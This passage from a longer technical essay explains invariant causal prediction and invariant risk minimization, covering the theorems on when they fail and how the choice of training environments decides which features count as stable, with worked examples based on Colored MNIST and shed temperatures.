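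Six of the eight pairs were correct. Random guessing would have been right about 9% of the time, and none of the other methods tested got more than two of eight right. This is good evidence that stability carries causal information in real data, though eight pairs is few for thousands of genes. With a looser requirement on model fit, ICP reported 21 pairs, of which 9 were correct. The check also couldn't tell direct causes from indirect ones, since deleting a gene can affect another through a third.

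Their other real dataset covered 4,739 American school pupils, and they asked which of 13 attributes affected whether a pupil went on to get a college degree. The data included no interventions, so they made two environments by splitting the pupils according to whether they lived within 10 miles of a four-year college. Of the 8,192 possible sets of attributes, 1,565 passed the test. Only the pupil's test score and having a father without a college degree had effects clearly different from zero across all of these sets. Both are plausible causes, but there was no experiment to check them against.

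The number of sets doubles with each extra variable. Thirteen attributes give 8,192 sets, and a hundred would give more than 10<sup>30</sup>. For the yeast data, Peters and colleagues first narrowed the candidates to ten genes for each target and then tested sets of at most three. Some such shortcut seems unavoidable, because Gu and colleagues prove that merely deciding whether any useful stable set exists is NP-hard, even with a linear model and only two environments. No method can therefore be fast on every such problem unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

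### From lists of variables to pixels

A more basic obstacle for photographs is that ICP needs a list of meaningful variables. Pixels are not meaningful variables, because the same pixel may show a hoof in one picture and grass in the next. If anything in the pictures has a stable relation to the word "cow", it is a pattern spread over thousands of pixels, and no subset of the pixels corresponds to it.

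IRM therefore learns its own variables. It splits the predictor into a representation Φ, which turns the picture into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. Writing R<sup>e</sup> for the average error in environment e, Arjovsky and colleagues state the objective on two levels:

- Choose Φ and w to minimize the sum of R<sup>e</sup>(w∘Φ) over the training environments,
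- subject to the condition that, in every training environment e, no other classifier on top of Φ would have a lower error than w.

The condition rules out a representation that includes grass if the best use of grass differs between countries. The upper level picks the most accurate of the remaining representations.

For the usual measures of error, IRM's condition means that the average value of the target, given the features, must be the same in every environment, whereas ICP requires the whole distribution to be the same. Suppose one shed is draughtier than the rest, so its temperature is more erratic but still rises by one degree for each degree outside. ICP would reject the outside temperature because the leftover errors are larger in that shed, but IRM would accept it. For a yes-or-no label, the two requirements coincide because the average determines the whole distribution. Lopez-Paz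 therefore restates IRM for classification as an independence requirement: once we know the features, knowing an example's environment should give us no further information about its label.

A weaker requirement admits more predictors, including some that use no features. The average temperature in the sheds is zero on this scale both on the coast and inland, so a rule that always answers "zero" is invariant. For a label such as "cow", a constant answer is invariant whenever cows make up the same share of the pictures in every environment. Colored MNIST has this property, so a rule that gave the label the same probability for every image would satisfy the condition there. Only the upper level of the objective excludes such rules, because they are so inaccurate.

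Unfortunately, the preference for accuracy also leads IRM to use the thermometer reading again. Suppose the training data come from the coastal and inland sheds that have the same type of thermometer. Predicting from the outside temperature alone and predicting from the average of the outside temperature and the reading are both invariant, with error variances of 1 and 0.5 respectively, so IRM would choose the average. If the gardener then bought a very bad thermometer, with an error variance of 100, the error variance of this rule would rise to about 25. ICP would have reported only the outside temperature. IRM would reach the same answer only if its training data included the shed with the worse thermometer.

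### The practical version

The two-level problem is hard to solve directly, because every candidate representation requires a separate search for the best classifier in each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues replace it with a single objective that they call IRMv1. The representation now produces the prediction itself, and the classifier shrinks to a single number w that multiplies the prediction and always equals 1. The method minimizes the sum, over the training environments, of

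R<sup>e</sup>(Φ) + λ × (the gradient of R<sup>e</sup>(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)<sup>2</sup>

The gradient measures how quickly the error in that environment would change if we scaled all the predictions up or down a little. If it is zero in every environment, rescaling would not reduce the error in any of them. The number λ sets how much weight invariance gets relative to accuracy.

For example, suppose the gardener predicts the shed's temperature as 0.8 times the thermometer reading. The ideal multiple is 0.67 on the coast and 0.91 inland, so the predictions are too large on the coast and too small inland. With squared error, the gradients are 0.64 and −1.92, and the penalty, which is the sum of their squares, is about 4.1. Predicting with the outside temperature gives a gradient of zero in both places. Between these two rules, ordinary training would select the thermometer rule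 because its total error is lower, 1.76 against 2. IRMv1 would select the outside temperature if λ were above about 0.06. But the average of the outside temperature and the reading also has a penalty of zero, and its total error is only 1, so IRMv1 would select the average over the outside temperature at any λ.

Arjovsky and colleagues show why it doesn't work to simply penalize the distance between w and the classifier that is best in each environment. Suppose the representation keeps the outside temperature and a faint trace of the thermometer reading, say a thousandth of it. The best classifier can then multiply the trace by a large number to recover the useful part of the reading. The distance between the classifiers is therefore huge when the trace is tiny, and drops to zero only when the trace vanishes. This penalty would not guide an algorithm that improves the representation by small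 steps towards the right answer. The gradient penalty, by contrast, shrinks smoothly as the trace does.

Fixing w at 1 excludes no invariant predictors in the linear case, because any invariant linear predictor can be rewritten in this form. The justification is weaker for neural networks, and later theorems describe cases in which IRM or its practical version fails.

### How many environments IRM needs

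The main guarantee for IRM covers linear models. It assumes that the target is a fixed linear function of some hidden features, plus noise that has mean zero and is independent of those features. The system observes only a linear mixture of these stable features and other features, which may be related to the target in any way. The guarantee also assumes that the stable features can be recovered from the mixture. This setup is a simplified version of the problem with pixels.

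Suppose a representation keeps r independent combinations of d observed inputs and gives an invariant predictor in the training environments. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that this predictor is invariant in all valid environments, including unseen ones, if there are more than d − r + d/r training environments and they are sufficiently diverse. With 100 inputs, a representation that keeps one combination needs more than 199 environments, and one that keeps 50 needs more than 52. Roughly speaking, each environment that differs from the others in a new way removes one degree of freedom from the set of predictors that could be invariant across the training environments.

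The formula's count tends to be higher than necessary. For the gardener's two inputs and one combination, it requires more than three environments, but the three sheds already rule out every invariant linear rule except the outside temperature and the constant zero. Arjovsky and colleagues found in their experiments that two environments were often enough.

The diversity condition is the more serious difficulty. They show that it holds for almost all environments, meaning that if we picked the relevant statistics at random, the chance of violating it would be zero. But real environments don't differ at random. The coastal and inland sheds differ only in their weather, and they violate the condition because the best prediction from both variables is the same in each. Photographs from many countries might differ a lot in landscape and light but hardly at all in how photographers frame a cow.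 After the first few countries, adding more would provide little evidence about framing.

The stable features the theorem recovers also need not be causes of the target, though they can be. The proof requires only that their relation to the target be linear and fixed. Causes enter only through the definition of a valid environment, which requires the target's average given its direct causes to stay the same. *Causal Effect Identification in Heterogeneous Environments from Higher-Order Moments* (2025) describes robust prediction as the main goal of methods like IRM and says they aren't guaranteed to recover direct causes. Arjovsky and colleagues tried to extend the theorem to nonlinear representations and couldn't, so it doesn't cover a neural network that learns from photographs.

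### The causes of a target and the meaning of a word

When their conditions hold, the strongest of these theorems identify the direct causes of a target chosen in advance. This result is local. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) makes this point about ICP, which isn't designed to recover the whole network of causes and effects. ICP is also meant to leave out the target's effects, but people recognize many things by their effects.

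In the shed example, the causal prediction doesn't use the thermometer, yet anyone who wanted to know how warm the shed was would look at the thermometer first. If the thermometer is decent, its reading alone is a more accurate guide than the outside temperature alone, both on the coast and inland.

Diseases work in much the same way. Whether someone has measles depends on exposure to the virus and on immunity, and a model that used only these two facts might predict measles reasonably well in any country. The model would not include the rash, and there is good reason to leave it out when searching for causes, because it looks different on different skin and is often milder in people with partial immunity. But physicians described measles by its fever and rash about a thousand years before anyone isolated the virus in 1954, so they must have had some concept of measles that didn't consist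 of its causes.

Gu and colleagues' example of cows and camels has the same structure if the target is the animal rather than the label. They treat body shape as the causal feature, which is right if the target is the label that annotators write. But a cow has its shape because it is a cow, and it is a cow because its parents were cattle, which no photograph of it shows. Its shape and the grass under it are then both effects of its being a cow. If environments disturbed every effect, a method that kept only causes would have to discard the shape along with the grass, leaving nothing in the picture to use.

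Invariance can still favor the shape, for two reasons unrelated to causes. First, the shape is an effect of being a cow that varies little between countries, which differ more in where they keep cows. Second, the shape is nearly enough to identify a cow. If every animal with that shape is a cow, the chance of a cow given the shape is 100% in any country, however common cows are there. So the best-known example in favor of invariance may work because the method fails to restrict itself to causes.

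Causes do settle the meaning of some words. Sunburn is a burn caused by the sun, so an identical burn from a hot iron is not sunburn. Measles has arguably become such a word, since a doctor today would say that a patient with the rash but without the virus doesn't have measles. Someone who searched for the stable causes of the illness might have found the virus, and most people would accept the correction. But that person would first have had to decide from symptoms alone which patients had the illness.

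For a word like "headache", ICP wouldn't even give people a correction to accept. Dehydration, influenza and loud music all cause headaches, and with enough data from enough places ICP might identify all three. That list would correctly answer what causes headaches, but someone who had never had one could learn all of it and still not know what the word means.

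## Theorems on when invariance training fails

Someone who wants only the stable features, whether or not they match anyone's concept, still needs a training method that finds them. The main guarantee for IRM covers linear models with many diverse environments. Several theorems show that outside those conditions IRM can select a rule that depends on the background, sometimes more heavily than the rule ordinary training would select.

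Invariance training can fail for several reasons. The idea itself is at fault if a rule satisfies the invariance condition exactly, with unlimited data from the training environments, and still uses the wrong features. The relaxation is at fault if the rule passes only because IRMv1, the practical version, checks for less than the full condition. The training algorithm may also fail to reach the best solution, or the sample may be too small to show what is stable.

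### Too few environments

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, study a model with a label and two groups of features:

- The label y is 1 with a fixed probability, and otherwise −1.
- The stable features equal y × μ<sub>c</sub> plus Gaussian noise, with the same μ<sub>c</sub> and the same amount of noise everywhere.
- The environment-dependent features equal y × μ<sub>e</sub> plus Gaussian noise, where μ<sub>e</sub> and the amount of noise can differ between environments.
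- The system observes some mixture of all these features, from which it could in principle recover each one.

In the model, the label causes the stable features, but Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that the stable features could equally well cause the label. Their theorems are therefore about stability, and apply whether the stable features are causes or effects of the label.

The paper proves that when the input is a linear mixture of the features, IRM succeeds only if there are more environments than environment-dependent features. Suppose a classifier can use one stable feature, shape, and two that depend on the country, grass and fences. The table gives the average value of each feature for cows. Camels have the same averages with the signs flipped, and each feature has noise with variance 1.

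| | Shape | Grass | Fences | Grass + fences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training country 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Training country 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Test country | 1 | −2 | −1 | −3 |

Grass and fences are each unstable, but their sum has the same relation to the label in both training countries, so a representation that contains the sum passes IRM's test exactly. If cows and camels are equally common, shape alone is right 84% of the time in training, the sum 98%, and the two together 99%, so IRM selects the combination. In the test country, where the backgrounds reverse, the combination is right 7% of the time.

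The proof generalizes this arithmetic. The best weight for a Gaussian feature is proportional to its average divided by its variance. A combination of background features can mislead IRM only if this ratio is the same in every environment, so each environment adds an equation that the combination must satisfy. If we added a third training country in which grass and fences both averaged 1, no combination of the two would work in all three countries, and IRM would have to rely on shape. If there are at least as many background features as environments, some combination almost always satisfies every equation. Using it alongside the stable features always lowers the training error, because it adds information. Rosenfeld and colleagues also show that a rule that uses only background features can beat the best stable rule in training, as the sum of grass and fences does here.

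With 100 inputs and a representation that keeps 50 combinations, the formula of Arjovsky and colleagues requires more than 52 environments. If the other 50 dimensions depend on the environment, the new theorem requires more than 50 environments and shows that 50 are not enough. This is a problem for photographs, which may have thousands of background features but seldom come from thousands of distinct environments.

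### Stable only where tested

More environments may not help as much when a model can learn nonlinear rules, as neural networks can. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a rule that, roughly, uses only the stable features if the background resembles one typical of a training environment. Otherwise it uses all the features, as ordinary training would.

The construction draws a ball around the typical background of each training environment, large enough to contain nearly all of that environment's examples. The share of training examples outside the balls shrinks exponentially as the number of background features grows. With 100 background features and one natural choice of radius, it is less than 4 in a million. The rule matches the best stable rule inside the balls, so its IRMv1 penalty is tiny. But if a new environment's typical background is moderately far from the training ones, almost all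 of its examples will fall outside the balls. If the background's relation to the label reverses strongly enough there, the rule is wrong on about 97.5% of examples.

The theorem shows that such a rule exists and would score well, but not that a network would learn it. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues note that the construction relies on environments that barely overlap, so a rule can memorize what each one looks like. Part of the problem is that the penalty tolerates tiny violations. The rest is inherent in the idea, because testing stability on the training environments can't restrict what a rule does with backgrounds that appear in none of them.

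Kamath and colleagues also ask when invariance in training environments carries over to others. Suppose a single parameter controls how the environments differ. Invariance may fail to carry over even if the data change continuously with the parameter. In their counterexample, a version of Colored MNIST, the first quarter of the parameter's range changes only how reliably color predicts the label, and the rest changes only how reliably the digit does. Even infinitely many environments from the first quarter wouldn't show that the digit becomes unstable later. If the change is analytic, meaning its behavior on any short stretch of the range fixes its behavior everywhere, and there are finitely many possible inputs, then almost any two environments are enough to identify the invariant predictors. Assuming analyticity rules out cases like Goodman's "grue", where something changes abruptly at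 a date nobody has reached.

### Several stable rules

IRM can pick the wrong invariant rule even when the training environments are enough to identify every invariant rule correctly. Kamath and colleagues build an example with two cues, each of which can be absent. Each cue, when present, is as reliable in one environment as in any other. The first cue is present equally often in every environment, but the second is common in some and rare in others. A rule that uses both cues can't be invariant, because the way they combine changes between environments.

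Ear tags could work like the second cue if they were equally reliable on every farm but some farms hardly used them. If all the training farms used many tags, IRM would learn a rule that used the tags instead of the other cue, because they gave a lower training error. On a farm with almost no tags, the rule would do little better than a constant guess. It would still be invariant, since a tag would mean the same thing on every farm.

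Invariance can also fail to remove a redundant feature. Suppose shape determines whether an animal is a cow. A representation that contains both shape and grass then passes the test, because grass adds no information in any country once we know the shape. A linear classifier could give some weight to grass, make no mistakes in training, and then misclassify animals when the grass changes.

Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues prove in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021) that invariance alone is insufficient in cases like this. They fix this by adding an information bottleneck, a constraint that favors representations that carry less information, so it would favor shape alone over shape with grass. They also prove that linear classification needs much stronger limits on how environments may differ than linear regression does, and that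 without such limits no method can succeed.

However, the bottleneck does not inherently favor shape. If every cow in the training data wore a yellow tag and no camel did, the tag would predict the label perfectly and carry less information than the shape. The bottleneck would then favor the tag, though few people would define a cow by its tag.

### A test that is too weak

Full invariance requires that no change to the classifier would improve it, but IRMv1 checks only whether rescaling all the predictions would help. Kamath and colleagues show that rules that use color can pass this weaker test, even in a problem as simple as Colored MNIST.

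In their two-feature version of the dataset, the digit group and the color each take the value 1 or −1. Suppose the digit is wrong 10% of the time, instead of the usual 25%, and the color is wrong 20% of the time in one training environment and 25% in the other. An invariant rule would follow the digit with 90% confidence and ignore the color. The relaxed version of IRM, which enforces IRMv1's test exactly, instead chooses a rule whose confidence depends on whether the cues agree:

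| | Digit right, environment 1 | Digit right, environment 2 | Confidence in the digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cues agree | 97.3% | 96.4% | 97.8% |
| Cues conflict | 69.2% | 75.0% | 64.7% |

In both environments, the rule's predictions are too confident when the cues agree and too cautious when they conflict. Scaling the predictions down would reduce the first error and increase the second, and the two effects cancel exactly. The rule therefore passes the test, and IRM selects it over the digit rule because it has lower training error.

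We can calculate when this happens. Write the prediction as w<sub>1</sub> × digit + w<sub>2</sub> × color, and measure the reliability of the cues by a for the digit and b for the color, where 1 means always right and 0 means no better than chance. With squared error, the relaxed condition is

w<sub>1</sub>² + w<sub>2</sub>² + 2ab·w<sub>1</sub>w<sub>2</sub> = a·w<sub>1</sub> + b·w<sub>2</sub>

Since b differs between the environments, the terms that contain b must balance on their own, which gives 2a·w<sub>1</sub>w<sub>2</sub> = w<sub>2</sub>. Either w<sub>2</sub> is zero, so the rule ignores color, or w<sub>1</sub> = 1/(2a). In the second case w<sub>2</sub>² = 1/2 − 1/(4a²), which is positive only if a² is greater than 1/2. The extra rules therefore exist when the digit is wrong less than 14.64% of the time or more than 85.36% of the time. For logistic loss, a common measure of error in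 classification, Kamath and colleagues find a similar failure when the digit is wrong less than 7.7% of the time. In the usual Colored MNIST, the digit is wrong 25% of the time, which is outside all of these ranges.

Adding environments doesn't remove these rules, because a rule that balances the terms in b passes for every value of b. When the digit is wrong 10% of the time, the relaxed version of IRM still chooses the color-dependent rule however many training environments there are, provided color is right more than 72% of the time in each. A heavier IRMv1 penalty moves the solution away from the one found by ordinary training and towards one that relies more on color. In a test environment where color is wrong 90% of the time, the average loss is 0.18 for the digit rule, 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.38 for the relaxed version of IRM.

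All three rules still give the same yes-or-no answers, because they follow the digit whenever the cues conflict. They differ only in confidence, so measuring accuracy would not reveal the failure. When Kamath and colleagues trained real networks on this version of Colored MNIST, IRMv1 and ordinary training had about the same test loss, so the predicted disadvantage of IRMv1 didn't fully appear.

### Repairs to the test

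Krueger and colleagues' *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) proposes a repair that compares the errors themselves across environments. In the usual Colored MNIST, the training error rates are 20% and 10% for the color rule and 25% in both environments for the digit rule. One version of REx gives the worst environment extra weight and the others negative weight, as if the trend between them continued. With weights of 2 and −1, the color rule scores 2 × 20 − 10 = 30%, which is worse than the digit rule's 25%. A simpler version, V-REx, adds a penalty proportional to the variance of the errors across environments. Krueger and colleagues found V-REx more stable and more effective.

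REx also assumes that the right rule is equally accurate everywhere. If annotators in one country labeled photographs more carelessly, a rule based on shape would appear to make more mistakes there, and REx would penalize it even though the annotators meant the same thing by "cow". V-REx also had little theory behind it at first. *Risk Variance Penalization* (Xie, Ye and colleagues, 2020) supplies some for a slightly different penalty, the square root of the variance, and shows that it can find an invariant predictor under certain conditions. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend their negative results to both penalties, so neither removes the need for enough environments.

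IRM requires the average label given the model's output to be the same in every environment. Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, reverse this and require the same average output given the label. They attribute the weakness of IRMv1, the relaxed version of IRM, to comparing each environment with a standard that is constant in full IRM but varies between environments in IRMv1. Their own relaxed condition compares the environments with each other, requiring the average of output × label to be the same in all of them. In the two-cue problem this average is a·w<sub>1</sub> + b·w<sub>2</sub>, which can stay the same as b changes only if w<sub>2</sub> is zero.

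The method has a guarantee for general linear problems if there are more environments than spurious dimensions and the environments differ in enough ways. Unlike the theorem of Rosenfeld and colleagues, the guarantee doesn't require Gaussian noise, but it does require the label and each value of the stable features to be equally common in every environment. The shadow on the X-rays in the earlier example would satisfy the full reversed condition, but the guarantee wouldn't apply, because tumors were more common at one hospital than at the other.

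### Failures of optimization

Invariance training can fail even with a correct objective if it doesn't reach the objective's best solution. In a small linear problem, Huh and Baidya found that IRMv1 had several local optima and that most training runs did not reach the right one. Their own objective had a single optimum, which every run reached.

Changing the optimizer can also help. On a version of Colored MNIST with a 10% error rate for the digit, IRMv1 trained in the usual way reached 52% test accuracy, hardly better than guessing. With an optimizer that adjusts the strength of the constraint during training, it reached 91%. The reversed condition reached 90% with the same optimizer, and a network trained on data where color was uninformative reached 94%. IRMv1 still had a much higher test loss than the reversed condition, 0.47 against 0.29, so it remained overconfident even with the better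 optimizer.

In *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2022) treat the problem as a conflict between goals. A solution is Pareto optimal if no other solution does better on one goal without doing worse on another. In the two-cue problem, the digit rule isn't Pareto optimal for training error and the IRMv1 penalty, because the color-dependent rule has a lower error and the same penalty of zero. No weighting of the two goals can therefore lead to the digit rule. Chen, Zhou and colleagues add V-REx as a third goal and prove that the combination leaves only the genuinely invariant rules, whatever the digit's error rate. Their optimizer adjusts the weights during training.

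On the version of Colored MNIST built to make IRMv1 fail, this method reached 83.7% accuracy, compared with 76.8% for IRMv1 and a theoretical best of 90%. V-REx alone reached 82.9%, so most of the improvement seems to have come from the added objective rather than the optimizer.

### Failures of sample size

In a finite sample, even the digit will predict the label correctly slightly more often in one environment than in another. A test that requires exact stability may then reject every useful rule. Kamath and colleagues took three environments in which the digit was wrong exactly 25% of the time and changed the rates to 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1%, with similar small changes for color. After these changes, the exact constraint no longer led to the digit rule but to a rule that gives the same answer for every image. IRMv1 tolerates such noise while its penalty is small, but it leads to the same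 constant rule once the penalty passes a certain strength. Kamath and colleagues know of no principled way to choose the penalty's strength.

A large network can also achieve a small penalty without learning invariant features. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (Yoshida and Slavakis, 2025) proves that a low enough training error guarantees a small IRMv1 penalty, whichever features the network uses. Error can't fall below zero, so if it is already close to zero, rescaling the predictions can't reduce it much. A network that memorizes its training pictures will therefore look invariant.

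Their repair computes the penalty for each example before averaging, so opposite errors no longer cancel, and then extrapolates between environments as REx does. In a simulation with two fairly similar environments, one version reduced the error in the weights on the stable features by 72% compared with IRMv1. The gains on images were smaller. The better version raised average accuracy across four datasets from 68.2% to 69.3%, and the other lowered it to 68.0%. The repair also can't help with complete memorization, because a network that fits every example perfectly has no penalty under either method.

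### When stable features are learnable

*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, a 2026 paper by Zhou, Li and colleagues, distinguishes whether the data determine the stable features from whether anyone could find them with a realistic amount of data and computing time. It mostly studies linear models with Gaussian noise, in which k of the d dimensions are stable.

Apart from some exceptional cases, the data identify the stable part if the environments differ in every spurious direction. This takes at least d − k + 1 environments, the same threshold Rosenfeld and colleagues found in their model. Fewer can be enough if the spurious features vary in a simpler pattern.

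The amount of data needed then depends heavily on how much the environments differ. In the model where the label shifts the spurious features by different amounts, the critical number of examples per environment is proportional to

k(d − k) / (number of environments × diversity²)

Well below this number, no method can reliably recover the stable part. Doubling the number of environments halves the required number, but doubling their diversity cuts it to a quarter. In simulations, raising the diversity from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of stable features correctly selected from 20% to 100%. In a separate comparison, collecting ten times as much data increased that share from 70% to 100%.

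Finding the stable features may be computationally infeasible even with enough data. Zhou and colleagues construct problems with one stable dimension that an exhaustive search could solve from a reasonable number of examples, but that no fast algorithm can solve if another problem is computationally hard. They find this assumption plausible but don't derive it from established results. The construction needs only two environments. The result concerns the worst case, and they list conditions that make the search easier, such as having only a few stable features among those observed, or having stable and spurious features that are uncorrelated within each environment. In their simulations, exhaustive search needed up to 27 times fewer examples than the best fast method.

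### Which failures concern human concepts

The failures of relaxation, optimization and sample size concern the first step, finding the features that are stable across the training environments. Even if we fixed all these failures, we would still have to ask whether people mean those features by the word. They also affect how we read experiments. If IRMv1 learns to rely on grass, the fault may be in IRMv1, so the result is only weak evidence that invariance and human concepts diverge.

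In the two training countries, the sum of grass and fences is exactly as stable as shape and predicts the label better. A person who knew what cows were would reject the sum without needing to see a third country. That person might be drawing on experience of many more environments than the system has, or might expect an animal's body to matter more than its surroundings for reasons unrelated to stability. The theorem doesn't settle which explanation is right, but it does imply that the person's reason couldn't have been the stability of shape in those two countries.

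The yellow tag is a harder case, since more environments of the same sort wouldn't reveal that a system relies on it. If every farm tagged its cows and nothing else, the tag would be stable everywhere, and a system that relied on it would make no mistakes. People would still call a cow a cow after the tag fell off. To learn that from data, the system would need examples of untagged cows, which someone would have to decide to collect.

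## How the choice of environments decides which feature counts as real

People choose how to group examples into environments, as well as which examples to collect. The grouping alone can determine which feature a search for stability keeps. In Colored MNIST, different groupings of the same images can lead the search to keep either the digit or the color.

### One pool of images, two splits

Suppose we shuffle together the two training environments of Colored MNIST and take 10,000 images. The digit and the color both match the label in about 6,375 of them. Only the digit matches in 1,125, only the color in 2,125, and neither in 375. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, use these proportions to show that two ways of halving a pool can give opposite answers:

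| | Both match | Only digit | Only color | Neither | Digit right | Color right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Color varies, first half | 3,000 | 750 | 1,000 | 250 | 75% | 80% |
| Color varies, second half | 3,375 | 375 | 1,125 | 125 | 75% | 90% |
| Digit varies, first half | 3,400 | 600 | 850 | 150 | 80% | 85% |
| Digit varies, second half | 2,975 | 525 | 1,275 | 225 | 70% | 85% |
| Whole pool | 6,375 | 1,125 | 2,125 | 375 | 75% | 85% |

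Each pair of halves adds up to the same pool. For instance, 3,000 + 3,375 and 3,400 + 2,975 both equal 6,375, and the other columns also match. If the halves differ in how well color predicts the label, a high digit means a 75% chance in both halves that the label is 1, so IRM should keep the digit. If they differ in how well the digit predicts the label, a red image means an 85% chance in both halves that the label is 1, so IRM should keep the color and reject the digit as spurious.

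Both cases use the same images. Moving 275 images in each direction turns one split into the other and leaves 94.5% of them where they were. If we halved the pool at random instead, both features would be stable and IRM would have no basis for rejecting either.

Lin and colleagues also tried this with real networks. They built a second dataset, MCOLOR, in which the color helps produce the label and the digit copies the label. In its test environment, the digit predicts the label correctly only 10% of the time. With the appropriate split for each dataset, IRM reached 66.4% test accuracy on Colored MNIST and 84.7% on MCOLOR. Networks given only the stable feature reached 72.1% and 85.0%.

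### What pooled data can't show

Lin and colleagues prove that the problem is general. Whatever process produced a pooled dataset with stable and spurious features, some other process would produce exactly the same data with different stable features. (They count a feature as stable if it is a direct cause of the label.) The proof changes the order in which the features appear. For Colored MNIST, the rival process would be:

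1. Toss a fair coin to choose the color.
2. Choose a label that matches the color 85% of the time.
3. Choose a digit that matches the label 75% of the time.

Both features then match the label in 0.85 × 0.75 = 63.75% of images, as before, and the other three proportions are also unchanged. In general, the proof uses a rule that holds for any probabilities:

P(stable, label, spurious) = P(spurious) × P(label | spurious) × P(stable | label, spurious)

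The right-hand side describes a process that starts with the spurious features, generates the label from them, and generates the stable features last. If there are several stable features, the proof demotes only one of them.

A method that uses only the pooled images and labels must therefore treat Colored MNIST and MCOLOR alike, so it can't find the right feature in both, however many images it has. Ordinary training happens to work on MCOLOR, where it reached 80.1% test accuracy, but it reached only 14.5% on Colored MNIST.

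The theorem doesn't make the two processes equally believable. Anyone who knows that people wrote the digits long before somebody colored them can dismiss the rival process, but the images and labels don't contain that information about where the data came from.

### Information that can settle the matter

Extra information about each example, such as when or where someone took a photograph, can make up for the missing environments. The method that Lin and colleagues propose looks for the grouping of this information that makes the model's features seem least stable, and trains the features to be stable under that grouping. Given some technical assumptions, it finds the right features if two conditions hold:

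- Once we know the stable features, the extra information tells us nothing more about the label.
- For each spurious feature, some grouping of the extra information shows that its relation to the label changes.

Lin and colleagues prove that the method needs both conditions. The method can throw away stable features if the extra information improves prediction of the label, and it can keep a spurious feature if no grouping exposes it.

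In one experiment, models predicted how expensive a house was compared with others built in the same year. They were trained on houses built up to 1950 and tested on newer ones. One method used the year of construction as extra information, without anyone having to specify which features of a house were spurious. Its average squared error was 0.33, compared with 0.48 for ordinary training and 0.45 for IRM with the houses sorted into ten-year periods.

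Another experiment used photographs of celebrities and asked whether each person was smiling, in data where smiling was correlated with gender. A model trained the ordinary way was right 47.6% of the time in the worst test environment. Adding one annotation, such as whether the person looked young, made no difference, but adding seven raised the figure to 67.3%. IRM reached 75.0% with environments based on gender. One of the seven annotations was high cheekbones, which seems a doubtful choice because smiling lifts the cheeks.

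That doubt is hard to resolve from the data. *Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023) points out that checking whether the environments preserve the stable relation requires knowing the stable feature, which is what we were trying to find. In practice people rely on what they know about causes. When Lin and colleagues classified land cover from satellite data and tested the result in Africa, accuracy was 58.3% with ordinary training, 62.5% with climate as extra information, and 66.1% with location instead. They say climate did worse than location because it helps to predict land cover, which violates the condition that the extra information should add nothing.

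### Splitting on an effect of the target

Peters and colleagues give a rule for making environments out of data from a single source. Researchers may split the data by any variable except the target, its effects, and hidden variables that influence the target. A variable fixed before the target, for instance, cannot be one of its effects. When the data are split this way, the target's relation to its causes is the same in every part.

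Colored MNIST shows what happens when someone breaks the rule against choosing environments by an effect of the label. Color is such an effect, so sorting the pooled images into red and green breaks the rule. Among the red images, a high digit now means a 94% chance that the label is 1, because red is also evidence for that label. Among the green images, it means a 35% chance. The digit had the same relation to the label throughout the original data, but it now fails the test for invariance because that relation differs between the two groups.

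The color passes trivially, because once we know that an image is red, knowing that it came from the red pile tells us nothing more. The split has therefore reversed the result for both features.

Real sources, such as hospitals, can have the same defect. Smoking causes tumors, so smokers in the general population have more of them. But patients go to a cancer center because a doctor suspects a tumor, so most patients there may have one whether they smoked or not. Comparing the center with an ordinary clinic could make smoking look like an unstable predictor, although its effect on the body is the same in both groups.

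Some sources of environments are safer. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models* (2017) looks for the causes of fertility rates in United Nations data and uses continents as environments. A country doesn't change continent because its birth rate falls, so continent is not an effect of fertility. The method also requires that continent affect fertility only through other variables in the analysis. That is harder to defend, since neighboring countries may share unmeasured customs that affect fertility.

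The same rule applies to the two splits of Colored MNIST. If the digit produces the label, sorting the images by something that is neither a cause nor an effect of the label will leave the digit predicting the label correctly 75% of the time in both halves. The split in which the digit's accuracy differs between halves must have been made some other way, most likely by someone who looked at the labels. But if the color produces the label, the other split is suspect. We can therefore apply the rule only if we already know whether the digit or the color produces the label.

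### Environments inferred from a model's mistakes

In *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery*, Matymov, Tran and Filippone (2025) describe a paradox. We need environments to tell which correlations are spurious, but we need to know which correlations are spurious to choose good environments. Several methods try to avoid this problem by inferring the environments from an ordinary model's mistakes.

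Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, propose a method known as EIIL, which has three steps:

1. Train a reference model on the pooled data in the ordinary way.
2. Sort the examples into two environments so that the reference model fails IRMv1's test for invariance as badly as possible.
3. Train a new model on these environments, using IRM or a similar method.

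Suppose the reference model for Colored MNIST relies entirely on color. The ideal sorting then puts the images whose color matches the label in one environment and the rest in the other. Color predicts the label correctly for every image in the first environment and none in the second, while the digit does so for 75% of the images in both (6,375 of 8,500 and 1,125 of 1,500). Color's accuracy differs much less between the original environments, where it is 80% and 90%. EIIL reached 68.4% test accuracy without being told the environments, compared with 65.5% for IRM with the original ones and 13.8% for ordinary training.

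It also helped on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto backgrounds, in which most land birds appear on land and most waterbirds on water. The lowest accuracy for any combination of bird and background rose from 60.3% to 78.7%. A method that was given the combinations reached 84.6%. On a task of detecting toxic online comments, the lowest accuracy for any group rose from 61.6% to 67.0%.

EIIL assumes that the reference model has learned the spurious feature. Creager (2023) says in *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* that the approach works "insofar as" standard training tends to learn such features. Creager and colleagues tested this by making the digit in Colored MNIST a more reliable guide to the label. When the digit was wrong less than 10% of the time, ordinary training learned the digit and did well, but EIIL failed because it built environments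 in which the digit looked unstable. EIIL worked at every noise level when they programmed the reference model to use color.

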